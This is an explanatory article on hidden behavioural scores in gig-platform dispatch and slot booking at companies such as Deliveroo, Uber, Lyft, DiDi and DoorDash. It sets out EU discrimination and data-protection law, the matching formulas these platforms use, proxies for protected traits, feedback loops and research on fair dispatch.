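# Hidden behavioural scoring in algorithmic task allocation

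## What task allocation systems do and what a hidden score is

Task allocation is how a work platform decides which worker is offered which job, or who may book which hours. Food delivery companies such as Deliveroo and ride-hailing companies such as Uber leave most of these decisions to software, because a large city produces thousands of orders in an evening and each one needs a worker within minutes. The companies usually describe the software as a tool that matches each job with a suitable worker by distance, time or demand. Some of these systems also use a behavioural score, a number or rank that the company computes from a worker's past conduct, such as attendance, acceptance of offers, speed or customer ratings. The score is hidden if the company does not tell workers that it exists, what goes into it, how much each input counts or how it affects allocation.

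Most couriers and drivers on these platforms are paid by the job, so their income depends largely on the jobs the system allocates to them. A courier whose score drops can lose much of a week's pay without being dismissed, warned or spoken to.

### From the customer's tap to the courier's phone

*Behind the scenes of Deliveroo's algorithm* (Purificato, 2021) describes two ways in which Deliveroo's riders in Italy could make themselves available for work. Under "free login", a rider opened the app and could then receive orders. Under "self-service booking", which Deliveroo ran until November 2020, riders reserved blocks of working time, called slots, in advance. Software forecast the week's demand, calculated how many riders it would take, and released a matching number of slots. Deliveroo opened the booking calendar in three waves, starting with the riders who had the highest scores. A rider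 with a low score could therefore lose the chance to deliver a Friday evening order days before the customer placed it.

The restaurant receives the order at 8.15 and dispatch begins, which is task allocation in real time. In a typical design, the software estimates when the food will be ready, finds the logged-in couriers who could reach the restaurant at about that time, ranks them, and sends an offer to one of them. If that courier refuses or doesn't respond within a short time, the software sends the offer to another. The ranking may use only distance and timing, but a company could add a behavioural score. Couriers who lost offers because of the score would have very little evidence of it, because their phones show only the offers they receive.

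A courier cannot book or receive work without an account. In *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover*, Turki (2026) describes the case of four Uber drivers who lost their accounts after Uber's systems flagged suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human intervention in the decision.

A platform selects workers at three points: when it decides who may log in or book hours, who receives an offer, and who keeps an account. A driver notices a deactivation at once, but can much more easily mistake poor slots and missing offers for a quiet night. A hidden score can therefore operate longest without complaints when it affects slots and offers.

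### Four degrees of concealment

A behavioural score can take the form of a percentage, a star rating, a membership tier or an internal label that workers never see. In a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the Court of Justice of the EU (2023) described a credit score as a forecast of a person's behaviour, based on the assumption that people with similar characteristics will act alike. A platform's score is often a simpler tally of one worker's own record, but it still serves as a forecast when the company gives next week's best hours to the people who turned up last week.

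Companies can conceal four separate things about a score:

- Its existence. Couriers see that some colleagues get better hours and do not know that a ranking lies behind it.
- Its inputs. Couriers know that the company scores them, but not whether a refused order or a late cancellation counts.
- Its weights. Couriers know that attendance and ratings both count, but cannot tell whether one missed slot outweighs fifty punctual deliveries.
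- Its use. A driver looks at a customer rating in the app every day and has no idea whether the company consults it when sending out offers.

Credit scoring provides documented examples of the middle two and of something close to the last. SCHUFA told a woman her score and outlined its method, but cited trade secrecy in refusing to disclose the elements of the calculation or their weighting. In the Court of Justice of the EU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month, based on an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. When the customer asked for an explanation, Dun & Bradstreet supplied information, including a score, that showed very good credit standing. The Vienna court handling the dispute saw clear indications that the profiling behind the refusal had reached the opposite result. A platform could similarly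 show couriers one rating and rank them by another, so the score a company discloses may not be the one it uses.

Companies have legitimate reasons for some secrecy. Competitors might copy a formula, and workers might game it. For example, a courier who knows that only a punctual log-in counts can log in on time and then not work. But *Unveiling 'Algorithm Governance'*, an article on labour platforms, argues that secretive algorithms reduce workers' say over both the price of a service and how they provide it. A hidden score isn't necessarily unfair, and a company can publish every detail of a score that still shuts disabled couriers out of the best hours. However, when the score is hidden, workers can't find out whether it is harming them.

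### Why companies call allocation neutral, and why they measure reliability

The claim of neutrality usually rests on two statements, that the same rule applies to everyone and that the data contain no personal traits such as religion, disability or race. Both can be true. In the Bologna litigation over Deliveroo's booking system, the two sides described the system in similar terms. Purificato notes that the unions called it "blind" to a rider's reasons for missing work, while the company spoke of its "unconsciousness".

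Leaving traits out of the data stops a formula from marking people down explicitly for their religion, but the formula can still count conduct that varies with religion, such as availability on Friday evenings. The legal guide *Indirect discrimination* makes the general point that treating people in different situations identically may put some of them at a particular disadvantage. A company that holds no data on disability will also struggle to check whether its formula disadvantages disabled couriers more than others.

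Platforms nonetheless have good reasons to measure reliability. Suppose a platform forecasts 40 orders an hour, assumes that each courier can deliver two, and releases 20 slots. If three couriers fail to log in, capacity falls to 34, and six orders an hour arrive late, go cold or never leave the restaurant. Each no-show (a failure to log in for a booked slot, whatever the reason) also keeps the slot from another courier who wanted the work. Similarly, a ride-hailing driver who accepts a trip and then cancels can leave a passenger stranded at an airport at midnight. Refusals also cause problems, because each one uses up time while the food waits. A platform that ignored all this would serve its customers badly, and its punctual workers would suffer too.

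A courier who misses a shift because they are in hospital leaves the same gap as one who overslept, but one bout of appendicitis is almost no guide to future attendance. A score that treats the two absences alike therefore records lost capacity fairly but predicts it poorly. Legislators have also limited what platforms may penalise. Italian law, as Purificato quotes it, prohibits platforms from excluding delivery riders, or reducing their work opportunities, because they did not accept a job.

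### The test for indirect discrimination

EU law distinguishes direct discrimination, which means treating a person less favourably on a prohibited ground, from indirect discrimination, which concerns rules that look neutral. Erica Howard, a legal scholar at Middlesex University, sets out the test for indirect discrimination, which has four steps when a court applies it to a score.

1. Identify the rule. The law speaks of an "apparently neutral provision, criterion or practice". Here it might be that a missed log-in lowers the score and a lower score delays booking.
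2. Name the protected trait. The main employment directive, Directive 2000/78, covers religion or belief, disability, age and sexual orientation, as Eurofound's *New framework equal treatment directive examined* lists them. Other directives cover race and sex. Care duties do not appear as a ground of their own, so a claim about them usually goes through sex, because women do more of the caring. Union activity is not listed either, but the Bologna court read it into "belief".
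3. Show a particular disadvantage. The rule must be one that *would* put people with the trait at a disadvantage compared with others. That conditional allows a claimant to argue from the way the rule works, without first counting victims. Numbers help where they exist: recital 15 of the directive, in the text on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, says that national rules may allow proof by any means, including statistics.
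4. Examine the justification. The rule survives if it serves a legitimate aim by means that are proportionate and necessary. Filling slots is plainly a legitimate aim. The harder questions are whether the score in fact reduces no-shows, and whether a milder rule, such as disregarding absences for illness, would do nearly as well.

A company can fail the test whether or not it meant to exclude anyone, and a rule that disadvantages a protected group can still be lawful if it is justified. For most behavioural scores, the main dispute is likely to be over the fourth step. Concealment causes problems earlier, because claimants can hardly challenge a rule they cannot describe. Purificato points out that Italian anti-discrimination procedure treats claimants more favourably on the burden of proof, which eases this problem somewhat. Purificato adds that the decree behind the procedure expressly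 covers self-employed people, which matters a good deal for riders because their contracts with Deliveroo described them as self-employed.

### The right of access and the limits on automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), is the EU's main law on personal data. Article 15 entitles people to find out whether a company processes data about them and to get a copy. Asking for this is called a subject access request. If the company makes automated decisions of the type Article 22 restricts, the person can also get "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences.

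Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the company must still let the person obtain human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision.

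The Court of Justice of the EU has held that producing a score is itself a decision when the score plays a determining role in the outcome. The case concerned the credit agency SCHUFA, which argued that it merely passed on information and that its clients decided whether to lend. The court found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The same reasoning ought to apply to a platform that ranks couriers by score and uses the ranking to decide who books shifts first. It is less certain whether losing a Friday evening shift is a "similarly significant" effect, though months of late booking would make a stronger case than a single evening.

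The *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment then held that the company must explain the procedure and principles "actually applied" to the person's data. A complex formula or a description of every computing step does not meet that duty, because an ordinary person could not follow it. The Court of Justice of the EU suggested that it could be enough to tell people to what extent different data would have changed the result. A courier might be told, for example, that missing two fewer slots would have given them access to the first booking wave. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the interests on both sides.

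The copy of the data that a worker gets through an access request can reveal that a score exists and some of its inputs, while the explanation of the logic concerns how those inputs are weighted and how the score is used. The explanation is only guaranteed for automated decisions, so a company that insists a human decides has a ground for withholding it. Because an access request returns only one person's data, it can show that a courier ranked low, but not that couriers with disabilities tend to rank low.

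Both rights may soon get weaker. A company can already refuse even a first request if it shows that the person made it only to manufacture a compensation claim, according to the Court of Justice of the EU's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-526/24* (2026). The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that the European Commission proposed in November 2025, would go further. The German political foundation Friedrich-Ebert-Stiftung (FES) warns that companies could refuse requests, or charge for them, where they think a person is exploiting the right for purposes other than data protection. Gathering evidence for an employment dispute could be such a purpose. FES reports that the first platform worker whom an Italian court recognised as an employee had relied on data from an access request.

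The package would also loosen Article 22. At present, an equally effective human alternative can count against a company's claim that its automated decision is necessary. Turki explains that under the amendment, such an alternative would no longer be enough on its own to defeat that claim. The package is not yet law. The member states agreed their position in October 2026, and White notes in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that negotiations between the institutions can start only once the European Parliament has settled its own. The United Kingdom has already replaced Article 22 with four new articles, according to the legal reference page *Automated individual decision-making*.

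### Kinds of evidence and the questions they can answer

Data protection law is one way to uncover a hidden score. The EU's Platform Work Directive of 2024 adds disclosure duties under labour law, and researchers, inspectors and workers have found other methods.

- Companies' own descriptions: what does the company say the system is for, and which inputs does it acknowledge?
- Discrimination rulings: did a particular scoring rule break the law, on the facts before the court?
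- Inspections and technical analysis of apps: what data and scores did the system handle at the time?
- Lawsuits for access to data: what does the company hold on a given driver, and what must it explain?
- Disclosures under labour law: what must a platform tell workers and their representatives without a lawsuit?
- Pooled trip records: what patterns in work and pay appear across many workers that no single worker could see?
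- Interviews and surveys: what do workers believe affects their offers, and how do they change their behaviour as a result?
- Outcome data by sex, race or another trait: do groups end up with different work or pay, whatever the cause?

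## How a behavioural score can enter a neutral allocation rule

Each of these kinds of evidence gives a partial view of a formula, so it helps to know what such a formula looks like and where a score could sit in it. Suppose that 40 orders and 50 free couriers are waiting in one district. Sending a courier to one order makes that courier unavailable for the other 39, so the software can't choose well by looking at one order at a time. Mathematicians call this the assignment problem. The company gives every possible courier-order pair a cost, for example the minutes the courier would need to reach the restaurant. The software then fills as many orders as it can, with at most one order per courier and one courier per order, and picks the set of matches with the lowest total:

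total cost = sum over all pairs of c(i, j) × x(i, j)

Here c(i, j) is the cost of sending courier i to order j, and x(i, j) is 1 if the software makes that match and 0 if it doesn't. Some companies instead give each pair a weight for how good the match is and maximise the total weight of the matches made, which is equivalent to minimising the total cost with the signs reversed.

### Nearest-worker dispatch and batch matching

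A simpler rule gives each order, as it arrives, to the nearest free worker. *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders* (Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues, 2023), which describes dispatch at the American ride-hailing company Lyft, gives an example in which this rule lengthens the total pickup time. Rider 1 requests a car at 6 pm, when driver A is three minutes away and driver B is two minutes away, so the rule sends B. At 6:01 Rider 2 requests a car from a spot five minutes from B and ten minutes from A, but only A is free. The two pickups take 12 minutes in total. If Lyft had waited for the second request and considered both together, it would have sent A to Rider 1 and B to Rider 2, for a total of 8 minutes.

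Batch matching means waiting briefly and then deciding several matches together. Lyft does this every few seconds, using a technique such as the Hungarian method, a 1955 procedure that finds the best set of matches without trying them all. The Chinese company DiDi does it every two seconds, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026). Uber's version has come up in lawsuits that drivers brought to get their data.

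Batch matching makes a hidden score harder for workers to detect. In Lyft's example, B is the closest driver to Rider 1 but doesn't get the trip, for reasons unrelated to B's record. When an order goes to a courier further away, the closer courier may have missed out because of a score, or because of another nearby order that they never saw.

The Hungarian method finds the matching with the best total for whatever numbers the company supplies. Azagirre and colleagues write that Lyft "can choose the vector of weights" to suit its objective, and that most improvements to its matching consisted of carefully choosing the weights and the filters, which remove some pairs before the matching starts. A behavioural score could be included in either the weights or the filters.

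### Adding a behavioural term

The simplest way to add one is to put a second term in the cost:

cost = minutes to pickup + w × (1 − reliability)

Reliability is a behavioural score between 0 and 1, such as the share of accepted orders that a courier went on to deliver. The company chooses w, the number of minutes of pickup time that a completely unreliable record counts as. In an invented example, courier A is 6 minutes from the restaurant and has a reliability of 0.70, while courier B is 8 minutes away and has a reliability of 0.95.

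| w | Cost of A | Cost of B | Who gets the offer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6.0 | 8.0 | A |
| 4 | 7.2 | 8.2 | A |
| 8 | 8.4 | 8.4 | Tie |
| 10 | 9.0 | 8.5 | B |
| 20 | 12.0 | 9.0 | B |

The couriers' reliability differs by 0.25, so the choice switches from A to B at w = 8, where 0.25 × w equals the two-minute difference between them. At w = 10, A's lower reliability counts as an extra two and a half minutes relative to B. That hardly matters in a quiet suburb where the next courier is 20 minutes away, but it could decide nearly every offer in a city centre with a dozen couriers within two minutes of each other. The company could still truthfully say that its software takes account of distance.

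A term like this can serve the stated aim of fast pickup. If a failed pickup delays the customer by 10 minutes on average, and A does fail 30% of the time, then A's expected pickup time is 6 + 0.30 × 10 = 9 minutes, against 8.5 for B. With w = 10, the formula therefore estimates the customer's wait more accurately, and choosing B shortens the expected wait.

The argument depends on two facts that a company could check. The first is how much delay a failed pickup actually causes. If it is 5 minutes, the expected times are 7.5 and 8.25 minutes, so A should get the order, and a w of 10 penalises A beyond what the forecast supports. The second is whether 0.70 is A's actual chance of completing this order, which it probably isn't if a fortnight in hospital pulled the figure down. Both facts matter at the justification step of the discrimination test. For example, a company that has never measured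 the delay from a failed pickup will find it hard to show that its w is proportionate.

### Multipliers and filters in published systems

Ride-hailing researchers more often multiply by a behavioural score than add it. In *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft II*, a collaboration between Lyft and the University of Chicago, Ekbatani, Niazadeh and colleagues (2026) simulated dispatch on 25 minutes of Lyft data from one American city. Their baseline offers each ride to one driver at a time and values each driver-ride pair at its match score multiplied by the driver's probability of accepting. They gave simulated drivers base acceptance probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 or 0.9, in proportions calibrated to Lyft's data, and used 1 ÷ (1 + distance) as a stand-in for Lyft's match score.

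With those numbers, a driver's base probability strongly affects who gets the offer. On an average ride, a driver with a base probability of 0.3 who is at the pickup point has a value of 0.3 × 1 = 0.3. A driver with a base probability of 0.9 who is two units of distance away has the same value, 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3, and would get the offer if they were any closer. The simulation doesn't establish that Lyft ranks real drivers this way, since the researchers isolated the main features of dispatch and left out much of the production system. They also studied a version with one acceptance probability for every driver, which they say a platform might prefer "for fairness or simplicity". A multiplier that is the same for everyone can't change which of two drivers gets a ride, so a company could easily take individual records out of this part of the formula by using one.

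Acceptance probability can also reflect a driver's distance from the ride, not just their record. The same team's companion paper, *Non-Exclusive Notifications for Ride-Hailing at Lyft I* (2026), notes that drivers who are further from a ride are more likely to reject it. The multiplier may therefore partly count distance a second time. How far it works as a behavioural score depends on whether the model behind it uses the driver's own history.

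The companion paper also gives an example of how small differences in reliability turn into all-or-nothing outcomes. A platform can notify several drivers about one ride, and the first to accept gets it. Four drivers have match scores of 10, 5, 4 and 1 and acceptance probabilities of 50%, 25%, 100% and 100%. The best plan is to notify the drivers with scores of 10 and 4. The driver with a score of 5 is a better match than the one with 4, but rarely accepts and might take the ride from the best match. This driver gets no notification, even though including them would lower the expected value of the ride only from 5.50 to about 5.48.

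DiDi has described production systems with the same ingredient. Sadeghi Eshkevari, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Wild*, report on a dispatcher that DiDi launched as the main one in a large international market. For each driver-order pair it computes:

weight = completion probability × (a × fare + b × future value − c × penalty)

Future value is an estimate of what a driver can earn after reaching the destination, and the penalty can be pickup distance, waiting time or anything else the business wants to discourage. The coefficients a, b and c are adjustable. Models trained on historical data estimate the completion probability. Because this probability multiplies everything else, a high fare can't fully offset a pair's low chance of completion.

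Newer systems may have no coefficient to look for. *GenMatch* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual industrial design predicts whether a driver will answer and whether either side will cancel, then combines the predictions in a hand-made formula. The paper's own system, which DiDi tested on live traffic in three cities, replaces the prediction, the formula and the matching with one trained model. The model takes in 140 pieces of information about each driver, and its inputs as a whole include historical behaviour. It has no single number like w for an inspector to read. The practical way to find out how a cancellation affects a driver's offers would be to alter the driver's history in the input, run the model again and see which offers change.

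Dispatch can work well without individual drivers' records. The system that Azagirre and colleagues describe uses the same model for all drivers to learn what a driver at a given place and time can expect to earn. Its published design does not score drivers' past conduct, and Lyft estimated that the system brought in more than $30 million a year in extra revenue.

### How a proxy arises with no trait in the data

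Suppose a company scores couriers by the share of Friday, Saturday and Sunday evenings they work. A courier who can't work Fridays, because of the Jewish Sabbath or because a former partner has the car that night, can score at most two thirds. The data don't include religion, disability or family status, but the Friday evening input is a proxy for such characteristics.

The effect of a two-thirds score depends on the cutoff. Suppose couriers need a score above 0.6 to book early, and the company averages over four weeks, or 12 evenings. A courier must then work at least eight of them. Someone who is free every evening can miss four for any reason and still qualify. The courier who can't work Fridays has only eight evenings available and must work all of them. If the company raises the cutoff to 0.7, that courier can't qualify even by working all eight.

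This score mixes up two things, whether couriers are available at busy times and whether they work the evenings they book. Availability on Fridays is relevant, as a company might point out, because that is when customers order. But the company could measure reliability separately by dividing the evenings worked by the evenings booked. A courier who never books Fridays but works every Saturday they book would then have a perfect record.

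Other inputs can be less obvious proxies. Because drivers reject distant rides more often, a driver who waits for work in a poorly served neighbourhood may build up a lower acceptance rate than an equally willing driver downtown. In a racially segregated city, acceptance rates could then vary with race. Reaction time may also be a proxy. When the first driver to accept wins the ride, a driver who taps more slowly because of age or a hand impairment will tend to get fewer rides. The companion paper on Lyft assumes that response times follow the same pattern for all drivers and reports having no statistical evidence for or against this, so the effect of reaction time remains unproven.

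### How one bad week can lock a courier out

A score can also create the record that later seems to justify it. In a second invented example, a courier's new score each week is the average of the old score and the share of that week's peak slots the courier worked. Couriers with scores above 0.6 book first and get 0.9 of the peak slots they want, while everyone else gets 0.4. All couriers want every peak slot and, when healthy, work every one they get.

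A courier with a score of 0.8 falls ill for a week and works no slots. The new score is half of 0.8 plus half of 0, or 0.4. The next week the courier is well again but books late, gets 0.4 of the peak slots and works them all. The new score is half of 0.4 plus half of 0.4, so it stays at 0.4.

| End of week | Courier who stays healthy | Courier ill in week 1 | Same illness, if the score counts only booked slots |
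|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.85 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.70 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.85 |

Scores above 0.6 climb towards 0.9, and scores below 0.6 settle at 0.4. One week of illness is enough to take even a courier who starts at 0.9 below 0.6, after which their score settles at 0.4. To get back above 0.6 in a single week, a courier at 0.4 would need to work more than 0.8 of the peak slots, but the booking system allows them only 0.4, so more effort doesn't help. After a few months, a manager comparing a courier at 0.9 with one at 0.4 would see that the first works nine peak slots in ten and the second works four. The manager might reasonably, but wrongly, conclude that the higher score identified the better worker.

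The outcome depends heavily on a detail of the score's definition. In the last column, the score measures the share of *booked* slots that the courier worked, so the returning courier scores 1 for the second week, rises to 0.70 and books early again. Leaving the week of illness out of the calculation would prevent the fall. Giving late bookers a somewhat larger share would help less, because their scores settle at whatever share they get, and they would recover only if it exceeded 0.6. The numbers here are invented, but Deliveroo's booking waves had the same basic elements.

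*A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases* (Pagan, Baumann and colleagues, 2023) calls this mechanism a feature feedback loop: a decision changes a person's measured characteristics while the underlying quality stays the same. Its standard example is a credit score, which rises when a borrower repays a loan, though only people who were given a loan can repay one. The paper describes several other loops that could also operate on a platform. In a sampling loop, couriers who get poor hours may leave, so the people the rule harmed gradually disappear from the company's data. A decision can also bring about the outcome it predicted, as when a lender charges a risky borrower more interest and so makes default more likely. Similarly, a platform that sent its least attractive orders to couriers with low acceptance rates would give them more reason to refuse. The paper also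 finds that feedback can reduce a bias, so a loop does not prove that a score is unfair, but it is a reason to examine the score over time.

### Four routes of drift from the stated aim

Ordinary engineering decisions can create a gap between what a system is for and what its formula rewards, even if the company doesn't intend it. This can happen in four ways.

An allocation rule may use a measurable stand-in for what the company actually wants. The company wants couriers who will turn up and deliver, but it can only record events such as log-ins, refusals and cancellations. Pagan and colleagues treat such measurements as imperfect substitutes for the quality that matters. Their accuracy depends partly on how many events are recorded. *Pricing, bundling, and driver behavior in crowdsourced delivery* (2025) analyses 654,343 offers that Meituan, China's largest food delivery platform, made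 to 4,955 couriers over eight days in 2022. Couriers accepted 89.1% of offers, almost a third of them never refused one, and the median courier refused only four. For most couriers, an acceptance score based on a similar period would depend on a handful of refusals at most. If the median courier refused four more orders one evening because a child was ill, their refusals would double.

A behavioural score can also enter through reuse, when a company builds it for one job and then finds it convenient for a second, where the same errors have different consequences. DiDi's completion probability helps set the weight of each pair, but Sadeghi Eshkevari and colleagues also use it as a filter. The filter removes pairs below a threshold before matching starts, to avoid sending drivers on trips that will probably fall through. A short distance or a good fare can offset a low probability in the weight,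 but nothing can offset it in the filter. They consider a higher threshold suitable at peak hours, when there are many alternatives, and their system adjusts the threshold by trial and error, according to how income, completed trips and accepted trips respond. If the probability reflects a driver's past conduct, the filter may be strictest in the hours when drivers most want to work. This second use is defensible and still related to the first, but using the same number to decide who may book next week's slots or who keeps an account would take it much further from what the model learned to predict.

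Tuning can also make a formula stop matching its description. At DiDi, an automated search tries different coefficients in a simulator and keeps those that do best on a chosen objective, such as total driver income. The objective could equally be revenue. Suppose a food delivery company tests values of w from 0 to 20 and adopts the one that produces the most completed sales. It might end up with 20 because cancellations fall. A courier's record would then outweigh several minutes of distance without anyone having decided that it should, while the company's help pages would still describe a system that finds the nearest courier.

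An objective that sounds good for workers, such as raising their total income, can still leave some of them earning less. Live tests of DiDi's dispatcher showed a gain of over 1.3% in total driver income, but that figure doesn't show how the gain was shared. If 100 drivers earn €100 each and a change cuts ten of them to €60 while the other 90 rise to €105.90, the total also goes up by 1.3%.

Finally, a model may learn from decisions that it caused. Pagan and colleagues give the example of hiring software that gets data on skills only for the candidates an employer hired. Dispatch data have the same gap. In GenMatch, the examples of good matches are completed trips, and the model learns to predict answers and cancellations only from offers that DiDi sent. A driver who gets few offers therefore produces little data that could show the system has underrated them.

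Liu and colleagues regard this as manageable, because the model can identify promising pairs it has never tried if they resemble successful trips. Their live tests give this some support, with completed trips per order rising by 3.86%, driver income rising by 2.99%, and completion improving most at busy times. These results are decent evidence that the system finds good matches overall, but weaker evidence that it does so for drivers with unusual patterns of work, who may not resemble the drivers in the completed trips. An average across all drivers would not reveal poor matches for this group.

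### What research on fair dispatch offers

Computer scientists have developed many methods for making dispatch fairer, but they define fairness differently. *HCRide* (2025), for example, describes a method meant to improve fairness between passengers without overriding drivers' preferences. A platform could adopt that method, announce that its dispatch is fair and leave its treatment of drivers largely unchanged.

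The research closest to food delivery is about how to divide a set of orders between couriers. Hosseini, Narang and Wąs (2023) started this line of work in *Fair Distribution of Delivery Orders* and showed that a fair division is often incompatible with the lowest total cost. With one depot, for example, the lowest-cost plan may be to have one courier deliver every order.

Hosseini and Schierreich (2025), in *The Algorithmic Landscape of Fair and Efficient Distribution of Delivery Orders*, extend the theory with a model of a depot, a road network that branches like a tree and a fixed group of couriers. They measure the workload of a bundle of orders as half the length of the shortest round trip that covers it, and this measure is the same for every courier. Their main standard of fairness is the *minimax share*. Each possible way of dividing the orders among the couriers has a heaviest workload,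 and the minimax share is the lowest of these. A division is fair if no courier's workload exceeds that share.

Hosseini and Schierreich add a standard of efficiency called non-wastefulness. A division of orders is wasteful if the company could move an order from one courier to another so that the first travels less and the second travels no further. For example, if a courier already passes a house on the way to a further address, a separate trip there by another courier is wasteful. They prove that a computer can check for waste quickly, and can remove it from any existing division without adding to anyone's travel. A platform could therefore apply this step to the divisions its current software produces.

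Finding a division that meets the minimax share is much harder. No method can do it quickly for every network unless P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false. This holds even if all road segments are equally long, and if their lengths differ, it holds with as few as two couriers. Fast methods exist for networks with few dead ends or few junctions.

Requiring exactly equal workloads causes a different problem. Suppose a depot on a straight road has one customer a kilometre to its left and two to its right, at one and two kilometres. Two couriers travel equal distances only if one serves the furthest customer and the other serves the two nearer ones. But the first courier then rides past a customer whom the second has to make a separate trip to reach. Having the first courier serve both customers on the right removes the waste, but that courier then travels two kilometres and the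 other only one. Hosseini and Schierreich use a network of this shape to prove that envy-freeness, which in their model means equal costs for everyone, can conflict with non-wastefulness.

None of this removes a biased score, because the theory treats deliveries as a burden. Hosseini and Schierreich have in mind charities and postal workers on fixed salaries, for whom a lighter round is a benefit. For a courier paid per order, a lighter round means less pay. Suppose there are three couriers and three orders on separate roads, one of them 6 km from the depot and the other two 1 km away. Someone has to make the long trip, so the minimax share is 6. The platform can send one courier on the long trip, give both short trips to the second and leave the third with nothing. No bundle exceeds 6 and there is no waste, so the division meets both standards. If the third courier gets nothing because of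 a low score, the theory provides no ground for complaint.

Even exactly equal workloads would leave most of the problem unsolved, because the model covers only a fixed group of couriers who are already at work. A score that decides who may book a Friday evening slot takes effect earlier. The software would then divide the evening's orders fairly, but only among the couriers whose scores had allowed them to book.

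Methods that equalise earnings address the problem more directly. *LLM-ODDR* (2025) uses a large language model to assign orders and gives preference to drivers who have earned less in the past. This preference is a kind of behavioural term, since it depends on the driver's record, but here a poor record helps the driver. It could offset some of the damage from a biased reliability score, but it can't help a courier who has failed to book a slot. It could also favour someone who works few hours by choice over someone who works long hours for low pay, unless the platform compares earnings per hour.

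Equalising need not reduce performance much. *RideSkill* (2026) tests a dispatch system with simulated fleets of 800 to 1,200 vehicles in the early evening and measures fairness by the spread between vehicles. Giving more weight to fairness narrowed the spread with little loss of performance in the version that doesn't send idle cars to busier areas. The extra weight made less difference in the version that does, because moving idle cars, which tend to be the lower earners, had already narrowed the spread.

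A small spread in earnings can hide a badly treated group. Suppose that 980 drivers earn €100 in an evening and the other 20, who all have a condition that makes them cancel more often, earn €50. The standard deviation is €7. It could also be €7 if every driver's earnings varied a little by luck and nobody was at a lasting disadvantage. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher would have to know who the 20 are and why they cancelled.

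## What companies say about their own systems

Judging whether an allocation system has drifted from its aim requires knowing what the company says the aim is. Platforms publish their aims in help pages, reward programme terms and engineering papers, and these sometimes disagree, even within one company.

Uber says on its help page *Matching riders with drivers*, as it stood on 1 December 2026, that it considers nearby riders and drivers in batches and pairs them to reduce the average wait. It calls location the most important element, and also lists vehicle type, local conditions and special requirements such as airport queues. It does not list drivers' past conduct, but Uber also runs a reward programme in which past conduct affects who gets a trip.

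### Uber's tiers

Uber Pro sorts American drivers into four tiers: Blue, Gold, Platinum and Diamond. Uber's terms, last modified on 5 August 2026, describe two versions of the programme. The new version covers most of the country, while the original still applies in New York City, Colorado, Washington and Oregon. In the new version, drivers earn points for completed trips, with extra points at certain times or places. They may also need to meet targets for acceptance rate, cancellation rate, star rating and a safe-driving score. The targets vary by city, and drivers look them up in the app.

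Drivers above Blue earn 5% more on most ordinary rides, and they also get several advantages in allocation:

- They receive a higher proportion of "exclusive" requests, which Uber offers to one driver at a time. Airport pickups, deliveries, premium rides and some other trips are exempt.
- When several drivers ask for the same trip through a feature called Trip Radar, higher tiers get priority.
- Platinum and Diamond drivers are more likely to get trips that passengers reserve in advance.
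- At some airports, Diamond drivers go to the front of the queue.

Some of this could serve the stated aim. A driver who rarely cancels may well shorten the average wait, just as a reliable courier can be worth a slightly longer pickup. The airport rule is harder to explain this way. Uber calls the queue "FIFO" (first in, first out), and the drivers in it are all waiting for the same passengers. Moving a Diamond driver to the front mostly changes who gets the fare and does little to shorten the passenger's wait.

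Uber calculates a driver's acceptance rate from the last 100 exclusive requests and counts an offer that the driver lets expire as a refusal. It calculates the cancellation rate from the last 100 accepted requests. Because both rates count requests instead of days, a week in hospital changes neither, which is an improvement on the attendance score in the earlier lockout example. But Uber resets points to zero every three months, so a driver who is ill for one of those months has a third less time to earn them.

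There is also a mild feedback loop, because Blue drivers get a smaller share of exclusive requests and so take longer to raise their acceptance rate. Suppose a driver has refused 40 of the last 100 exclusive requests, evenly spread, and the city requires 75% acceptance. If the driver now accepts everything, four old refusals drop out of the record with every ten new requests, so it takes about 38 requests to get down to 25 refusals and meet the requirement.

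The original version has fixed national figures for most of its conditions. To reach a higher tier, a driver needs enough points, a rating of at least 4.85 stars, a cancellation rate of at most 4% and the minimum acceptance rate that Uber shows in the app. To keep the tier, the driver needs at least 4.75 stars, at most 10% cancellations and at least 75% acceptance, or 60% in Denver. A driver who misses any of these drops to Blue, but gets the tier back after meeting them all again within the same three-month period.

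In California, the tier also affects when food couriers can log in. According to Uber's announcement of 2 June 2026, Gold couriers can reserve working hours 24 hours before those in the bottom tier, Green. Platinum and Diamond couriers can go online at any time without a reservation. This tiered access resembles Deliveroo's booking waves, except that Uber publishes the thresholds. Higher tiers also get priority for better-paid restaurant deliveries.

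Couriers also need points for these tiers, and in the wider American programme Uber has weighted those points by time of day. A delivery earns six points between 5 pm and 9 pm, three at lunchtime and one at any other time. Uber has set Platinum at 50 points, which takes nine dinner deliveries, 17 at lunchtime or 50 at other times. Customers order more at dinner, but a parent who can't work evenings needs nearly twice as many deliveries to reach the same tier, even if all of them are at lunchtime. The points may therefore be a proxy for care duties.

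### DoorDash's rating

*Overall Dasher Rating*, published by the American food delivery company DoorDash, listed six inputs to a courier's score as of 23 November 2026: acceptance rate, completion rate, customer rating, on-time rate, quality rate and the number of orders in the last 30 days. Once couriers have made 50 deliveries, their total score determines whether they have Silver, Gold, Platinum or no status. Higher status gives them priority for the best-paid orders and, through a reward called Offer Boosts, for all offers. DoorDash tells couriers that Platinum couriers can expect the shortest waits on average, followed by Gold, Silver and then everyone else.

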